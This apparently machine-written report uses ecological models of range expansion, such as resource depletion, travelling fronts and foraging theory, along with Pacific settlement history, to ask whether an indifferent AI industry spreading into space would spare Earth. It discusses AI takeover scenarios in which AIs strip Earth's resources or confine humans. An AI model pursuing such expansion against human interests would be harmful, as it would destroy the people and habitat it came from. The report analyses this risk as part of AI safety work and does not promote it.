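# Do expanding populations spare the place they started from? Evidence from ecology and human frontiers, and what it implies for AI and Earth

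## What is being asked, and what does a reader need from ecology to follow the answer?

A range expansion is the spread of a population into places where it did not live before. Ecologists have studied expansions of microbes, insects, toads and mammals, archaeologists have studied those of early humans, and economic historians have studied frontiers of farming, logging and mining. This report uses "expander" for any population, economy or machine industry that grows by consuming resources and spreads into new places. What happens to the place where an expansion began matters to anyone who manages a pest or a forest. The question has also entered the debate about artificial intelligence, because an AI that built its own factories and power plants would be an expander that started from Earth.

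This report tests the expectation that, because the universe is big, a powerful AI with no interest in humans would go elsewhere and leave Earth alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early version at an AI summit, where, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that AIs would find most resources in space and not "in our thin film of biosphere". The chemist Ugo Bardi puts the idea in ecological terms in *The Limits to AIs*. A solar panel in space near Earth receives about 1,360 watts per square metre without night or cloud, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Bardi compares the result to a treeline. Trees outcompete grass for light, but they cannot grow above a certain altitude, so the grass survives there.

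Some writers reject the inference. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an indifferent AI would not give up even a tiny share of its resources for nothing. Others think that people might survive for reasons unrelated to the size of space. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that sparing people would take so few resources that slight concern for them, or trade, could be enough. Noah Smith argues, in a passage from Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), that an AI able to rewrite its own desires could stop wanting more.

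Other expanding populations can show what tends to happen when nobody is trying either to protect the starting point or to destroy it. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff 2023) already uses them this way, collecting cases such as the loss of large animals after humans arrived and the loss of island birds to invasive mammals. Its estimates of the share of species that a newly capable species drives extinct range from 0 to 67 percent, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524 percent. The arithmetic mean is about thirteen times the geometric mean because a few severe cases account for much of the arithmetic mean, so it matters why some cases are severe and others mild.

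### Three meanings of "starting habitat"

The starting habitat, the place where an expansion begins, can mean three different places: a species' native range, its first foothold in a new region, or an economy's home region. The muskrat's native range is the North American wetlands where it evolved. Its first foothold in Europe was the countryside around a farm near Prague, from which five muskrats escaped in 1905. Their descendants invaded the European continent in less than three decades (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*). The Atlantic seaboard was the home region of the United States economy that spread west in the nineteenth century.

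A finding about one of these places need not hold for the others. In its native range, a species lives among predators, parasites and competitors that evolved alongside it, and its numbers have usually had a long time to settle. *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the edges of native ranges often lie close to the limits of what the species can tolerate, whereas many invasions advance well inside those limits, while the population is still far from balance. At a first foothold, the resident species have not evolved alongside the newcomer. What the newcomer does there also has no direct effect on its native range. Muskrats in Bohemia take no food from Ohio and return nothing to it, so a healthy marsh in Ohio is poor evidence about the ponds near Prague.

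A home region can import timber, food and ore from newly settled land on its frontier and so take less from its own land. But the same railways and ports let it strip its own hills to equip the frontier, so we need evidence to tell which effect is larger.

Earth would be a home region for a machine industry, since the first factories and launch sites would stand there. It would also resemble a first foothold, because living things on Earth have never adapted to such a consumer. It would least resemble a native range, because although an AI would come out of human civilisation, no predator or parasite has evolved to limit it. Evidence that species do little harm where they evolved is therefore less reassuring about Earth than evidence that they do little harm at a first foothold would be.

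### Untouched, used or consumed

Three outcomes are possible at a starting point:

- Untouched: the expansion takes nothing from the place.
- Used but still liveable: the expander takes resources, perhaps permanently, and those who lived there before can carry on.
- Consumed: the former residents can no longer live there.

In this report, sparing a place means leaving it in either of the first two conditions. Bardi's forecast fits "used but still liveable" because in it AIs mine what remains of Earth's ores and may keep some equatorial land for solar panels, while people live on in the temperate and polar regions with few minerals.

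The residents of a place can survive even if the place does not. Redwood Research describes a possible future in which AIs consume Earth, boiling the oceans, but keep humans alive in a shelter. The answer also depends on whose home is in question. *Invading and Expanding* reports catching no native pygmy shrews in the core range of the invasive greater white-toothed shrew in Ireland, but a farmer looking over the same fields might notice no change.

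### Growth, limits and resources

A population with ample resources grows exponentially, which means in proportion to its own size:

dn/dt = rn

Here n is the number of individuals (or of factories), t is time, and r is the growth rate per head, births minus deaths. The doubling time is T = ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69/r, so a population growing at r = 0.35 per year doubles about every two years. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and thirty doublings multiply it by about a billion.

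Such growth can fill a large space sooner than its size suggests. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, according to Yudkowsky's essay. If an industry already used all of that light and somehow kept doubling at a steady pace, it would need the Sun's whole output after about 31 more doublings, or 62 years if each doubling took two years.

Real populations run into limits. The standard description is logistic growth, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838:

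dn/dt = rn(1 − n/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the largest population a place can support indefinitely. When n is a tenth of K, growth per head is still 90 percent of r. At half of K it has fallen to half of r, and at K it stops. A population above K shrinks towards it.

The logistic equation treats K as a given number and leaves out the resources behind it, and these come in two sorts. A renewable resource regrows or is resupplied, like prey or sunlight. A non-renewable resource is a fixed stock, like ore. If R is the amount of the resource and each consumer takes an amount c per year, then

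renewable: dR/dt = g(R) − cn

non-renewable: dR/dt = −cn

where g(R) is the yearly regrowth or resupply. Consumers of a renewable resource can reach a balance in which they take each year what the year brings. Consumers of a fixed stock cannot, because every year's use leaves less, and without recycling no population can live on such a stock indefinitely. K has no useful value there. Renewable resources also differ among themselves. Hunters who kill too many deer this year will find fewer fawns next year, but a panel that catches today's sunlight takes nothing from tomorrow's. The harm a panel does is to whatever lies in its shade.

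How far will a consumer run a resource down? Ecologists answer with a quantity called R-star, written R*, the resource level at which a consumer's births just balance its deaths. *Species pool distributions along functional trade-offs shape plant productivity–diversity relationships* has the simplest derivation. If growth per head is fR − m, where f measures how well the consumer captures the resource and m is its death rate, growth is zero at

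R* = m/f

If m is 0.2 per year and f is 0.01 per year for each unit of resource, R* is 20 units. As long as more than 20 units remain, the population grows and eats more, and the level falls towards 20. A newcomer that has the same death rate but captures the resource twice as well has an R* of 10. A resident species that needs 15 units to maintain its numbers will die out once the newcomer has lowered the level to 10, although the newcomer never attacks it and may never meet it.

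The ecologist David Tilman predicted from this that where several species compete for one limiting resource, the species with the lowest R* should win. The prediction has held up fairly well. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a survey in which about 75 percent of tests agreed with Tilman's theory, and a review of 25 studies on phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae) in which all but two strongly supported it. Animals with longer lives are harder to test, because few experiments can run long enough for their numbers to settle. In *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*, Murrell and Juliano (2012) avoided this wait by raising single generations of three mosquito species on different amounts of detritus and estimating R* from how well each generation did. The estimates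 predicted competitive ability. The evidence is strongest for small organisms in containers, but the logic requires only a consumer that multiplies while it can and a resource that it shares with others.

### Front and core

None of these equations includes geography, but an expansion has a front, which is its moving outer edge, and a core, which is the area behind the front that the expander has occupied longest. In invasions the core is typically crowded and stable, and density often falls towards the front, as Haubrock and colleagues describe. Fronts are rarely tidy lines, since a few long-distance travellers may found satellite colonies far ahead, which grow and later merge with the main population. As the edge moves on, ground that was once front becomes core.

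The standard equation for a spreading population adds movement to logistic growth:

∂n/∂t = rn(1 − n/K) + D ∂²n/∂x²

The curly ∂ marks a rate of change in one variable while the other stays fixed. The symbols are:

- n, the population density at a given place and time, for example nests per kilometre
- t, time, and x, position along a line
- r, the growth rate per head when the place is nearly empty
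- K, the carrying capacity, now as a density
- D, the diffusivity, which measures how fast random movement scatters individuals, in square kilometres per year
- ∂²n/∂x², the curvature of the density profile, which is positive where a place holds fewer individuals than the average of its neighbours, so that more wander in than out, and negative where it holds more

The Fisher-KPP equation is named after the statistician Ronald Fisher and three Soviet mathematicians, Kolmogorov, Petrovskii and Piskunov, who published work on it in 1937. In *Invading and receding travelling waves of the Fisher-KPP equation*, Weatherley, Jenner and Dallaston (2026) call it the canonical equation of its type for studying invasions.

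A population that starts in one limited area and follows this equation ends up advancing at a constant speed of

2√(rD)

The front's speed can be derived from its outermost edge, where n is tiny compared with K and the crowding term n/K can be ignored. Suppose that density there falls off with distance as e^(−λx), where λ is the steepness of the edge. Putting this into the equation gives a speed of Dλ + r/λ, which has a minimum of 2√(rD) at λ = √(r/D). *Speed and shape of population fronts with density-dependent diffusion* (Stokes, Rogers and James, 2024) shows that a slower front is impossible because it would require negative densities at the edge. A population that starts in a limited area settles on this minimum speed.

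K does not appear in the formula. The few individuals at the edge determine the front's speed, and crowding in the core does not affect it.

Field data partly agree with the formula. The ecologist John Skellam plotted the square root of the area that muskrats occupied in Europe against the year and got a straight line, which is what a constant speed predicts. The oak processionary moth fits the formula less well. It established itself in South-West London in 2006 after arriving on imported oaks. *Reaction-diffusion models of invasive tree pest spread* (McKeown, Wadkin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier survey estimates that the moth spread at 1.66 kilometres a year up to 2014 and 6.17 from 2015 to 2019. New nests usually appear about half a kilometre from the parent nest. With that distance built into the paper's model, the speed in kilometres per year equals r, so the faster figure implies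 almost 500-fold growth each year at the edge, which is hard to believe for an insect that breeds once a year. Occasional long jumps, one of the explanations already proposed for the acceleration, seem more likely.

In this equation, the starting point fills up and does not empty as the front moves away. Du and colleagues restate the proven result that density rises towards K at any fixed place the front has passed, while it stays near zero far ahead of the front. Once the area behind the front has filled evenly, the density profile there is flat and its curvature is zero, so as many individuals wander into each place as wander out. Only logistic growth remains, and that stops at K. Stokes and colleagues also tried versions in which animals move more when crowded, and density behind the front still climbed to K.

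In the equation, any small population grows, but 744 of the 1,466 bird introductions in a global data set that Du and colleagues cite failed to establish. Its fronts can only advance, though Weatherley and colleagues have built a variant in which they can also retreat. The most important limitation for a starting habitat is that K never changes, however long the expander has been feeding there. In the laboratory expansions of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, populations at the margin were denser than those in the core, the reverse of the usual prediction, and a model that tracked both the resource and its consumers fitted their growth significantly better than the logistic curve did.

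## What is left at the starting point once a population has spread?

The logistic equation keeps K fixed, so an answer needs a second equation, for the resource itself. Suppose that each consumer eats a fraction a of the resource per year, which comes to aR units, and converts each unit into e offspring, while consumers die at a rate m. Then

resource: dR/dt = g(R) − aRn

consumers: dn/dt = eaRn − mn

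where R, n and g(R) are, as before, the amount of the resource, the number of consumers and the yearly regrowth. The equations would also fit a population of factories, with m as the rate at which factories wear out and e as the number of new ones that a unit of material yields.

### A resource that regrows

The number of consumers stops changing when births equal deaths. That happens when eaR = m, or at

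R* = m/(ea)

This is the earlier formula, R* = m/f, with f split into feeding and conversion.

Suppose m = 0.1 per year, e = 0.5 and a = 0.01 per year, in a place that holds 100 units of food when nothing feeds there. Each of the first arrivals eats 1 unit a year and produces 0.5 offspring from it, so after deaths the population grows at 0.4 per year and doubles in less than two years. Food becomes scarcer as they multiply. At 20 units, each consumer eats 0.2 units a year and produces 0.1 offspring, just enough to replace those that die. R* is therefore 20, a fifth of the undisturbed level. If a doubles to 0.02, R* halves to 10.

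Regrowth does not appear in the formula. A more fertile place supports more consumers, and they hold the food at the same 20 units. The number of consumers does depend on regrowth. If the food regrows logistically, with g(R) = qR(1 − R/100), regrowth matches consumption when

n = (q/a)(1 − R*/100)

With q = 0.5 per year, the place supports 40 consumers when a is 0.01 and 22.5 when a is 0.02. The better feeders are fewer because they leave less food to produce the next year's supply. The population is largest, at 62.5, when a is 0.004. These much poorer feeders leave half the food uneaten. If food instead arrives at a constant I units a year, as sunlight does, the population settles at n = eI/m, which does not depend on a. Better feeders are then just as numerous and still leave less behind.

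Food and consumers rarely reach this balance smoothly. Consumers keep multiplying until the food has fallen to R*, and by then there are too many for the regrowth to feed. The food drops below 20, consumers die back, and the food recovers. With these numbers, the swings shrink and both populations settle.

### A fixed stock

If nothing regrows, g(R) is zero and there is no balance to settle at. The consumers' numbers still peak when the stock falls to R*. They decline after that, but a declining population goes on eating, so the stock ends well below R*. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and shows how far:

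dn/dR = −e + eR*/R

The stock starts at R₀ with a handful of consumers and ends at Rₑₙ𝒹 when the last of them has died. Since n is close to zero at both ends, the gains and losses in between must cancel, which gives

(R₀ − Rₑₙ𝒹)/R* = ln(R₀/Rₑₙ𝒹)

For R₀ = 100 and R* = 20, Rₑₙ𝒹 is about 0.7. The population peaks at 24 consumers when 20 units remain, then eats more than 19 of those 20 before dying out. Epidemiologists use the same equation to calculate how many people are still uninfected when an epidemic ends.

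| Feeding rate a | R* | Consumers that a regrowing resource supports | Units left of a fixed stock of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 50 | 62.5 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 40 | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 22.5 | 0.005 |

Feeding ability affects what remains of a fixed stock far more than what remains of a regrowing resource. From the first row to the last, the amount left falls to a fifth for a regrowing resource and to less than a four-thousandth for a fixed stock. The equations assume that consumers can reach every unit, so anything out of reach, such as prey in burrows, remains in addition to these amounts.

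In *Range Expansion of Heterogeneous Populations*, Reiter, Rulands and Frey (2014) modelled bacteria spreading through a fixed stock of food. Each cell uses one unit of food to reproduce, and no cell dies. Because m is therefore zero, R* is also zero, and the cells behind the front consume all the food. The simulated cells differed in how they divided their effort between reproduction and movement. Fast reproducers did best for roughly the first 15 generations, but cells that gave about equal effort to each later dominated the front. The centre was left without food whichever type did best. This did not slow the expansion, because here too the leading edge sets the speed.

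### Feeding in the core and at the margin

So far *a* has been constant, but in living populations it can evolve, and may evolve differently in the core and at the front. Emanuel Fronhofer and Florian Altermatt tested this in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions* with *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled freshwater swimmer that eats bacteria and doubles its numbers in four to five hours. They joined pairs of 20-millilitre vials by a tube with a tap. One vial started with about 10,000 *Tetrahymena* per millilitre and the other held only bacteria in fresh medium. They opened the tap for four hours, moved everything that had swum across into a new pair of vials, gave it time to grow and opened the tap again. They did this twelve times in 24 days, which is more than a hundred doubling times, to create a front that kept entering fresh food. To represent the core, they kept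 populations in identical vials and did not let them cross. They ran six replicates of each.

At first, fewer than 1 percent of the *Tetrahymena* swam across while the tap was open. By day 24, about 20 percent of those at the margin did. Swimming speed had risen by 30 percent at the margin and fallen by 60 percent in the core. Part of this change was inherited. After two days (about ten doublings) in identical conditions, the margin populations were still 8 percent faster than at the start, and the core populations were still 12 percent slower.

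The higher density at the margin appeared both during the expansion and in a later growth test in fresh medium. On the same amount of food, however, core populations grew faster. Fronhofer and Altermatt attribute this to a trade-off between swimming and feeding. In a crowded core, individuals that feed faster leave more offspring, so selection raises the feeding rate even though the whole population then has less to eat. At the margin, selection favours good swimmers, which seem to be poorer feeders. They eat fewer bacteria, so the bacteria can support more *Tetrahymena*. The table above shows the same pattern, with 40 consumers at the lower feeding rate and 22.5 at the higher one. Lighter feeding at the margin would be a by-product of selection for movement, so it is not evidence that selection favours restraint.

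Fronhofer and Altermatt inferred the depletion of the core from the density of *Tetrahymena*. They fitted their consumer–resource model to those densities alone, using separate measurements of bacterial growth. Populations that could not leave stood in for the core. Vials that emigrants had left gave qualitatively the same result, but the procedure had removed the best swimmers from them each round, which Fronhofer and Altermatt thought too extreme to represent a natural core. They also added bacteria to the core from time to time, which would not reliably happen in an ordinary starting habitat. A simulation of 100 patches in a row supports their explanation, because densities were higher at the far end than at the start, but it assumed the trade-off between movement and feeding.

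An earlier model had produced the opposite pattern of density, with low numbers at the front and high numbers in the core. *Trade-offs and the evolution of life-histories during range expansion* (Burton, Phillips and Travis, 2010) simulated individuals that divide a fixed budget among reproduction, dispersal and competitive ability. Offspring inherit the division, with occasional mutations. Individuals at the front devoted 29 to 48 percent of the budget to dispersal and at most 7 percent to competitive ability. In a population that was not spreading, individuals devoted at most 7 percent to dispersal and 37 to 51 percent to competitive ability.

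The two results differ because of how each model treats K. In the simulation by Burton and colleagues, a juvenile in a crowded patch survives with probability

K × (its own competitive ability) / (the sum of all competitive abilities in the patch)

These probabilities add up to K over all the juveniles, whatever their abilities. Competition determines which juveniles get a place, but the number of places is an input to the model, so a core like this cannot become depleted. In Fronhofer and Altermatt's model, the animals compete by eating, and a population of strong competitors can therefore reduce the number of places.

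Density is also a poor guide to the state of a starting habitat, because a sparse population of efficient feeders can leave less food than a dense population of inefficient ones. Both studies find stronger competitors in the core than at the front, but neither shows that expansion made the core stronger. Burton and colleagues found nearly the same traits in the core as in a population that had never spread, and the core in the *Tetrahymena* experiment was a population that had no chance to spread. In both studies, expansion produced a front that competes less strongly for food and left the core about as it would have been if nobody had moved out.

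It is unclear how widely the trade-off between movement and feeding holds. In *Trait shifts during range expansions*, Peterson combined 355 comparisons of core and edge populations from 44 studies, covering 27 species of plants and animals. Dispersal was higher at the edge by about a third of a standard deviation, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.08 to 0.60. Energy-related traits, including foraging and metabolism, showed no consistent difference, though some individual comparisons were significantly higher at the edge and others significantly lower. If better dispersers usually fed less well, foraging should have been lower at the edge more often than it was higher. Peterson cautions, however, that such traits may depend on local conditions.

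An evolution experiment with bacteria, *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, is closer to the *Tetrahymena* result because it also found the reverse of the usual prediction for core and margin. Some populations lacked the gene *fimA* and could not spread within their tubes, so all their cells in effect lived in a core. In these populations, mutations in genes for taking up and using resources reached higher frequencies. The cells also ended up fitter in flasks, where conditions are uniform and success depends more on foraging and fast growth.

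### Cells that leave and cells that stay

Random movement is only one way to spread. Many bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. They also consume many of these chemicals, so a crowd of bacteria can create the gradient it follows by using up the chemical where it is. More of the chemical remains further out, so the cells swim outward.

In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler put *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, at one end of a closed capillary tube that contained oxygen and an energy source such as the sugar galactose. A sharp band of cells soon moved down the tube at a constant speed, and under some conditions a second band followed. When there was too little oxygen to burn all of the energy source, the first band used up more than 99 percent of the oxygen. The second band then exhausted the energy source, provided that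 the cells could use it without oxygen. Keller and Segel (1971), summarizing these experiments in *Traveling Bands of Chemotactic Bacteria*, report that some cells always stayed at the end where Adler had put them.

Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel described such a band with two equations:

∂R/∂t = −kn

∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² − χ ∂/∂x[(n/R) ∂R/∂x]

R is the concentration of the chemical that the cells follow, and n is the density of cells. Each cell consumes the chemical at a constant rate k. D is the diffusivity, as in the Fisher-KPP equation, and χ is the strength of the attraction. The last term describes cells moving up the gradient, which depends on how steep the gradient is relative to the concentration. The model has no growth term because bands form even when cells do not multiply. In the model, bands form only if χ is larger than D, since otherwise random movement scatters the cells faster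 than the attraction gathers them.

The speed of the band follows from simple bookkeeping. N cells consume Nk of the chemical per hour. A band that moves at speed v along a tube of cross-section A enters a volume Av per hour, which contained R₀Av of the chemical. If the band leaves nothing behind, the two amounts are equal and

v = Nk/(AR₀)

Keller and Segel estimated that one of Adler's bands, which was following the amino acid serine, contained 300,000 cells, each consuming 2 × 10⁻¹¹ millimoles of serine an hour. The tube had a cross-section of 0.0025 square centimetres and a starting serine concentration of 0.002 millimoles per cubic centimetre. These figures give a speed of 1.2 centimetres an hour. The observed speed was about 2 centimetres an hour, a reasonable match given how rough the estimates were.

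In this model, R and n both fall to zero far behind the band, which means the cells strip the place and then all leave. But in Adler's tubes some cells stayed behind, and later work explains why. The model's cells can stay together only if they detect gradients in vanishingly small concentrations. *Chemotaxis as a navigation strategy to boost range expansion* (Cremer, Honda and colleagues, 2019) compared versions of the model and found that with a realistic limit on detection, cells drop out of the back of the band and cannot catch up, and the band slows towards a halt. *Mathematical Modeling of Cell Collective Motion Triggered By Self-Generated Gradients* (2021) describes the same leakage, which occurs because the gradient at the back is too shallow to carry stragglers along. Cell division can replace the lost cells, so in a band that lasts, cells keep dividing while others drop out along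 its path.

Cremer and colleagues tracked the shed cells directly. They placed *E. coli* at the centre of a plate of soft agar, a gel loose enough for the cells to swim through. The gel contained plenty of glycerol, which the cells eat but cannot sense, and a trace of the amino acid aspartate, which attracts them but supports little growth. The population advanced at about 3.2 millimetres an hour. With a small amount of glycerol and no aspartate, it advanced at 0.62, close to the 0.59 that the formula 2√(rD) gives for the measured growth rate r and diffusivity D.

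In the advancing population, cells in a dense ring at the front ("pioneers" in the paper) drifted outward, while the "settlers" behind them had no gradient to follow and could only grow where they were. Random movement kept turning some pioneers into settlers. The ring used up the aspartate but moved on well before the glycerol ran out, and the settlers multiplied on the glycerol that remained. This strain doubles about every 70 minutes on glycerol, so the density at a given spot climbs steeply after the ring passes. Without an attractant, the population left no nutrients behind its front.

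The pioneers left while food was still abundant. Biologists have often seen chemotaxis as a response to starvation, but in these experiments the cells swam fast for as long as they were growing steadily and slowed sharply once they began to starve. Cells that were still at the starting point when the food ran out had largely lost the ability to leave. Guided expansion also produced a larger total population than unguided expansion in the same medium, so the cells as a whole consumed more.

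Guided expansion of this kind requires room to swim. *Life in a tight spot* (2026), a paper on bacteria in soil, also describes a front that follows an attractant while growth fills in behind it. In finer soils the pores confine the cells, which weakens chemotaxis and makes the front more likely to advance slowly through growth alone. In the tightest spaces the cells jam together, and dividing cells push their neighbours outward. It is not yet known whether confinement has this effect when the attractant and food are different substances, as they were in the agar experiments.

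The leaders also make it harder for others to follow. In *Self-Generated Chemoattractant Gradients*, Tweedy, Knecht and colleagues (2016) used simulations and laboratory experiments to study cells that break down the chemical that attracts them. A dense leading group moved in a clear direction, while the cells behind it had no direction. The leaders create the steep gradient that guides them by destroying the attractant, and the gradient moves away with them.

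Predators that spread through their prey leave a similar pattern, and the loss at the centre can be seen directly. In *Structured foraging of soil predators unveils functional responses to bacterial defenses*, Rossine, Vercelli and colleagues (2022) put about a hundred cells of the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* in the middle of a layer of glowing *E. coli* and measured how the glow faded as the amoebae ate. The bacteria had already stopped growing, so their supply was nearly fixed. The edge of the colony moved outward at 5.2 micrometres a minute, and it reached that speed before the amoebae had eaten a substantial part of the bacteria. In a zone behind the edge, the share of bacteria eaten doubled about every 1.45 millimetres towards the centre, which at the colony's speed means it doubled about every four and a half hours at any given spot. The bacteria at the centre were used up,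 and this depleted area grew over time.

Amoebae at the edge moved at 3 micrometres a minute, mostly outward, while those 2.5 millimetres further in moved at 0.8 micrometres a minute in no particular direction. When Rossine and colleagues washed cells from both places and put them in clean dishes without food or gradients, the edge cells stopped moving mostly outward but were still faster. Two other species of soil amoeba, one of them only distantly related, also moved faster at the edge than in the interior.

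## Does moving outward take pressure off the starting point?

The amoebae and bacteria emptied the middle of their dishes while fresh food remained further out. But a single animal that can feed in several places often leaves each one before the food runs out. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when it should leave. His result, the marginal value theorem, is the best theoretical reason to expect an expanding population with somewhere better to go to spare the place it started from.

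### When one forager should move on

The theorem applies to food that comes in patches. *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1988) describes these as separate feeding areas with poorer ground between them. Food in a patch becomes harder to find the longer an animal feeds there. Under Charnov's rule, the animal should leave when its rate of gain drops to the average it can get across the whole habitat, counting travel time.

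Suppose that an animal has eaten a share 1 − e^(−t) of a patch after feeding there for a time t. One unit of time is then enough to eat 63 percent of the food. If the trip to the next patch takes a time τ, the animal's average rate of gain is

(1 − e^(−t)) / (t + τ)

The average is highest if the animal leaves when its current rate of gain, e^(−t), has fallen to the same value. Setting the two equal gives

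e^t = 1 + t + τ

and the share of food left behind is e^(−t).

| Travel time τ | Time spent in the patch | Share left uneaten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 66% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.61 | 7% |

So a forager spares most of a patch if the next one is close, and very little if it is far away. Applied to Earth, the theorem implies that the harder it is to get into space, the more an expander would use up before leaving.

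The forager also needs a supply of fresh patches. If nothing regrows and it has to revisit patches, it should stay as long the second time as the first, because the food in every patch has shrunk by the same proportion. With a travel time of 0.1, 66 percent of the original food remains after one visit, 43 percent after two and 29 percent after three.

The most important condition is that the forager has only one body, so staying in a half-empty patch takes time it could have spent in a full one. If it could be in both at once, it would have no reason to leave behind any food worth eating.

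### A population can stay and go

When a population spreads, some members leave and others stay and breed. Those that stay don't have to do as well as those that leave. They only have to replace themselves, which they can do until the resource falls to R*. In the earlier example, R* was 20 units out of 100, and it would have been 20 no matter how rich or close the next place was. Similarly, a company that opens a mine abroad can keep its old mine running, and an AI that could run many copies of itself would not have to choose between Earth and space.

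Emigration can still help the starting point, because it affects the population there in the same way as extra deaths. Suppose that a fraction x of the consumers leaves each year and none come back. With m, e and a as before (e is again the number of offspring per unit of food), numbers hold steady when the resource is at

R = (m + x)/(ea)

If a tenth of the consumers leave each year, the resource level at which the home population stops growing rises from 20 units to 40. A regrowing resource then supports 30 consumers at home instead of 40, while a fixed stock of 100 units ends with about 11 left instead of 0.7. To hold a regrowing resource at 90 units, 35 percent of the consumers would have to leave every year.

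This relief lasts only while departures outnumber arrivals. In the Fisher-KPP equation they stop doing so once the surrounding area has filled.

If a machine industry shipped complete factories into space, it would take the materials in them from Earth. Small "seed" factories that grew using asteroid material would take little material from Earth, but nearly all of the industry's equipment would remain there.

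### Filling the best place first

The marginal value theorem describes one forager, and the ideal free distribution applies the same idea to a whole population choosing where to live. Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas developed it in 1969 to explain how birds spread over habitats. It is "ideal" because individuals choose the best place available and "free" because nothing stops them moving there. Kennett, Anderson and Winterhalder (2006) explain how it works in *The Ideal Free Distribution, Food Production, and the Colonization of Oceania*. The first settlers take the best habitat. As their numbers grow, they use up food or get in one another's way, and the habitat becomes less attractive. Once it is no better than the still-empty second-best habitat, people start to settle there too. From then on the two habitats decline together, since anyone who could do better by moving would move.

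For example, let the quality of the home habitat be 100 − n₁, where n₁ is the number of people in it. Let a second habitat be poorer but roomier, with a quality of 60 − n₂/10, where n₂ is the number of people there. The first 40 people all stay at home. When the total population reaches 150, home has 50 people and the second habitat has 100, and the quality of both is 50. The second habitat has absorbed 100 of the last 110 people, yet home is more crowded than it was before anyone left. If quality stands for births minus deaths, growth stops when quality reaches zero everywhere, with 100 people at home and 600 in the second habitat. Home would also have ended up with 100 people if nobody had left, so the second habitat only delayed the crowding there.

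The outcome is different if the population starts in the poorer habitat. Suppose that 30 people live there and then discover the better one. All 30 should move, because the better habitat has a quality of 70 even with all of them there, and the old one offers at most 60. The old habitat stays empty until the population passes 40, when people begin to move back. Bardi's comparison of sunlight in space with sunlight on the ground makes Earth the poorer habitat. If he is right, the model predicts that an expander would leave Earth alone at first and return when space had become too crowded to be any better. The model also assumes that everyone can move easily, which is less realistic for infrastructure such as power stations than for birds.

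When people have to give something up to move, the home habitat comes under more pressure, because they will stay until it is worse than the alternative by at least as much as they would lose by moving.

Kennett and colleagues also describe two variations. In the despotic version, strong competitors or early arrivals defend the best habitat and push others into worse ones. The best habitat is then less crowded than it would be if everyone could settle freely, but only its owners benefit. In the other, the Allee effect, a place improves at first as more people arrive, for example because they clear fields and build irrigation. This gives people a reason to stay at home, since an empty habitat is unattractive to the first few who go there. But once some have gone, each new arrival improves the new place, and others may follow so quickly that the old habitat empties for a time.

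### The settlement of the Pacific

Kennett and colleagues used the model to explain why people settled the Pacific islands in bursts. People crossed from New Guinea to the Bismarck Archipelago and the northern Solomon Islands between 35,000 and 29,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found no sign of anyone further east for more than 25,000 years after that. About 3,300 years ago, makers of a patterned pottery called Lapita appeared in the Bismarcks, and after another 200 to 400 years people began to settle the islands from Vanuatu to Samoa. They then paused for more than 1,500 years. They reached Hawaii and Easter Island about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 800 years ago.

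The home islands deteriorated before people moved on. At Matenkupkum, a cave on New Ireland in the Bismarcks, the layers from the last 10,000 years contain far fewer of the largest shellfish than those from more than 20,000 years ago. During the long pause further east, people in Fiji, Tonga and Samoa cleared forests, and soil washed off the hillsides into the valleys. They built terraces to hold the remaining soil, and by about 1,200 years ago Fijians were living in fortified villages. The ideal free distribution predicts this decline before migration, and farming would have lengthened the pauses through the Allee effect.

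Settlers had left 25 small islands, including Pitcairn and Norfolk, before Europeans arrived. Kennett and colleagues link their departure to the collapse of native animal populations on islands with little potential for farming. People did leave these islands alone, but only after using up much of what had supported them.

Anderson suspects that the first Lapita settlers were mainly foragers who took the best food on each island and moved on, much like Charnov's forager. Kennett thinks they also did some farming. Even light foraging can wipe out particular species, because a forager that leaves two-thirds of the food in a patch may still have eaten all of the animals that were easiest to catch. In New Caledonia, the animals that early settlers wiped out included a giant ground-nesting bird, a crocodile and a horned tortoise.

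The Pacific evidence has other possible explanations. Better boats could have set off each burst of settlement, since the sail seems to have arrived at about the same time as Lapita pottery, and the large double-hulled canoe came later. Changes in the wind may also have made eastward voyages easier in some periods. The model ignores the difficulty of moving, which is a big simplification for voyages of up to 3,700 kilometres. Kennett and colleagues also call their evidence "meager and mainly qualitative". It supports the claim that people used their home islands heavily before leaving more strongly than the claim that they left because of that heavy use.

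### Foragers that return to a base

A seabird with a chick to feed can fly a long way for food, but it has to bring it back. In 1963 the biologist Philip Ashmole proposed that large seabird colonies therefore deplete the fish around them. As a colony grows, the birds have to fly farther, until they can no longer feed enough chicks for the colony to keep growing.

This reasoning combines the two models above. Suppose a bird has ten hours to fetch a load of fish. Next to the colony, it can spend all ten hours fishing. At a place where the round trip takes five hours, it has five hours left to fish, so the fish there must be twice as easy to catch to make the trip worthwhile. Birds that choose well will therefore keep fishing near the colony until prey there is half as dense as at the distant place. If travel took no time, the birds would deplete every place to the same level. Because travel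 takes time on every trip, they deplete the area around the colony most.

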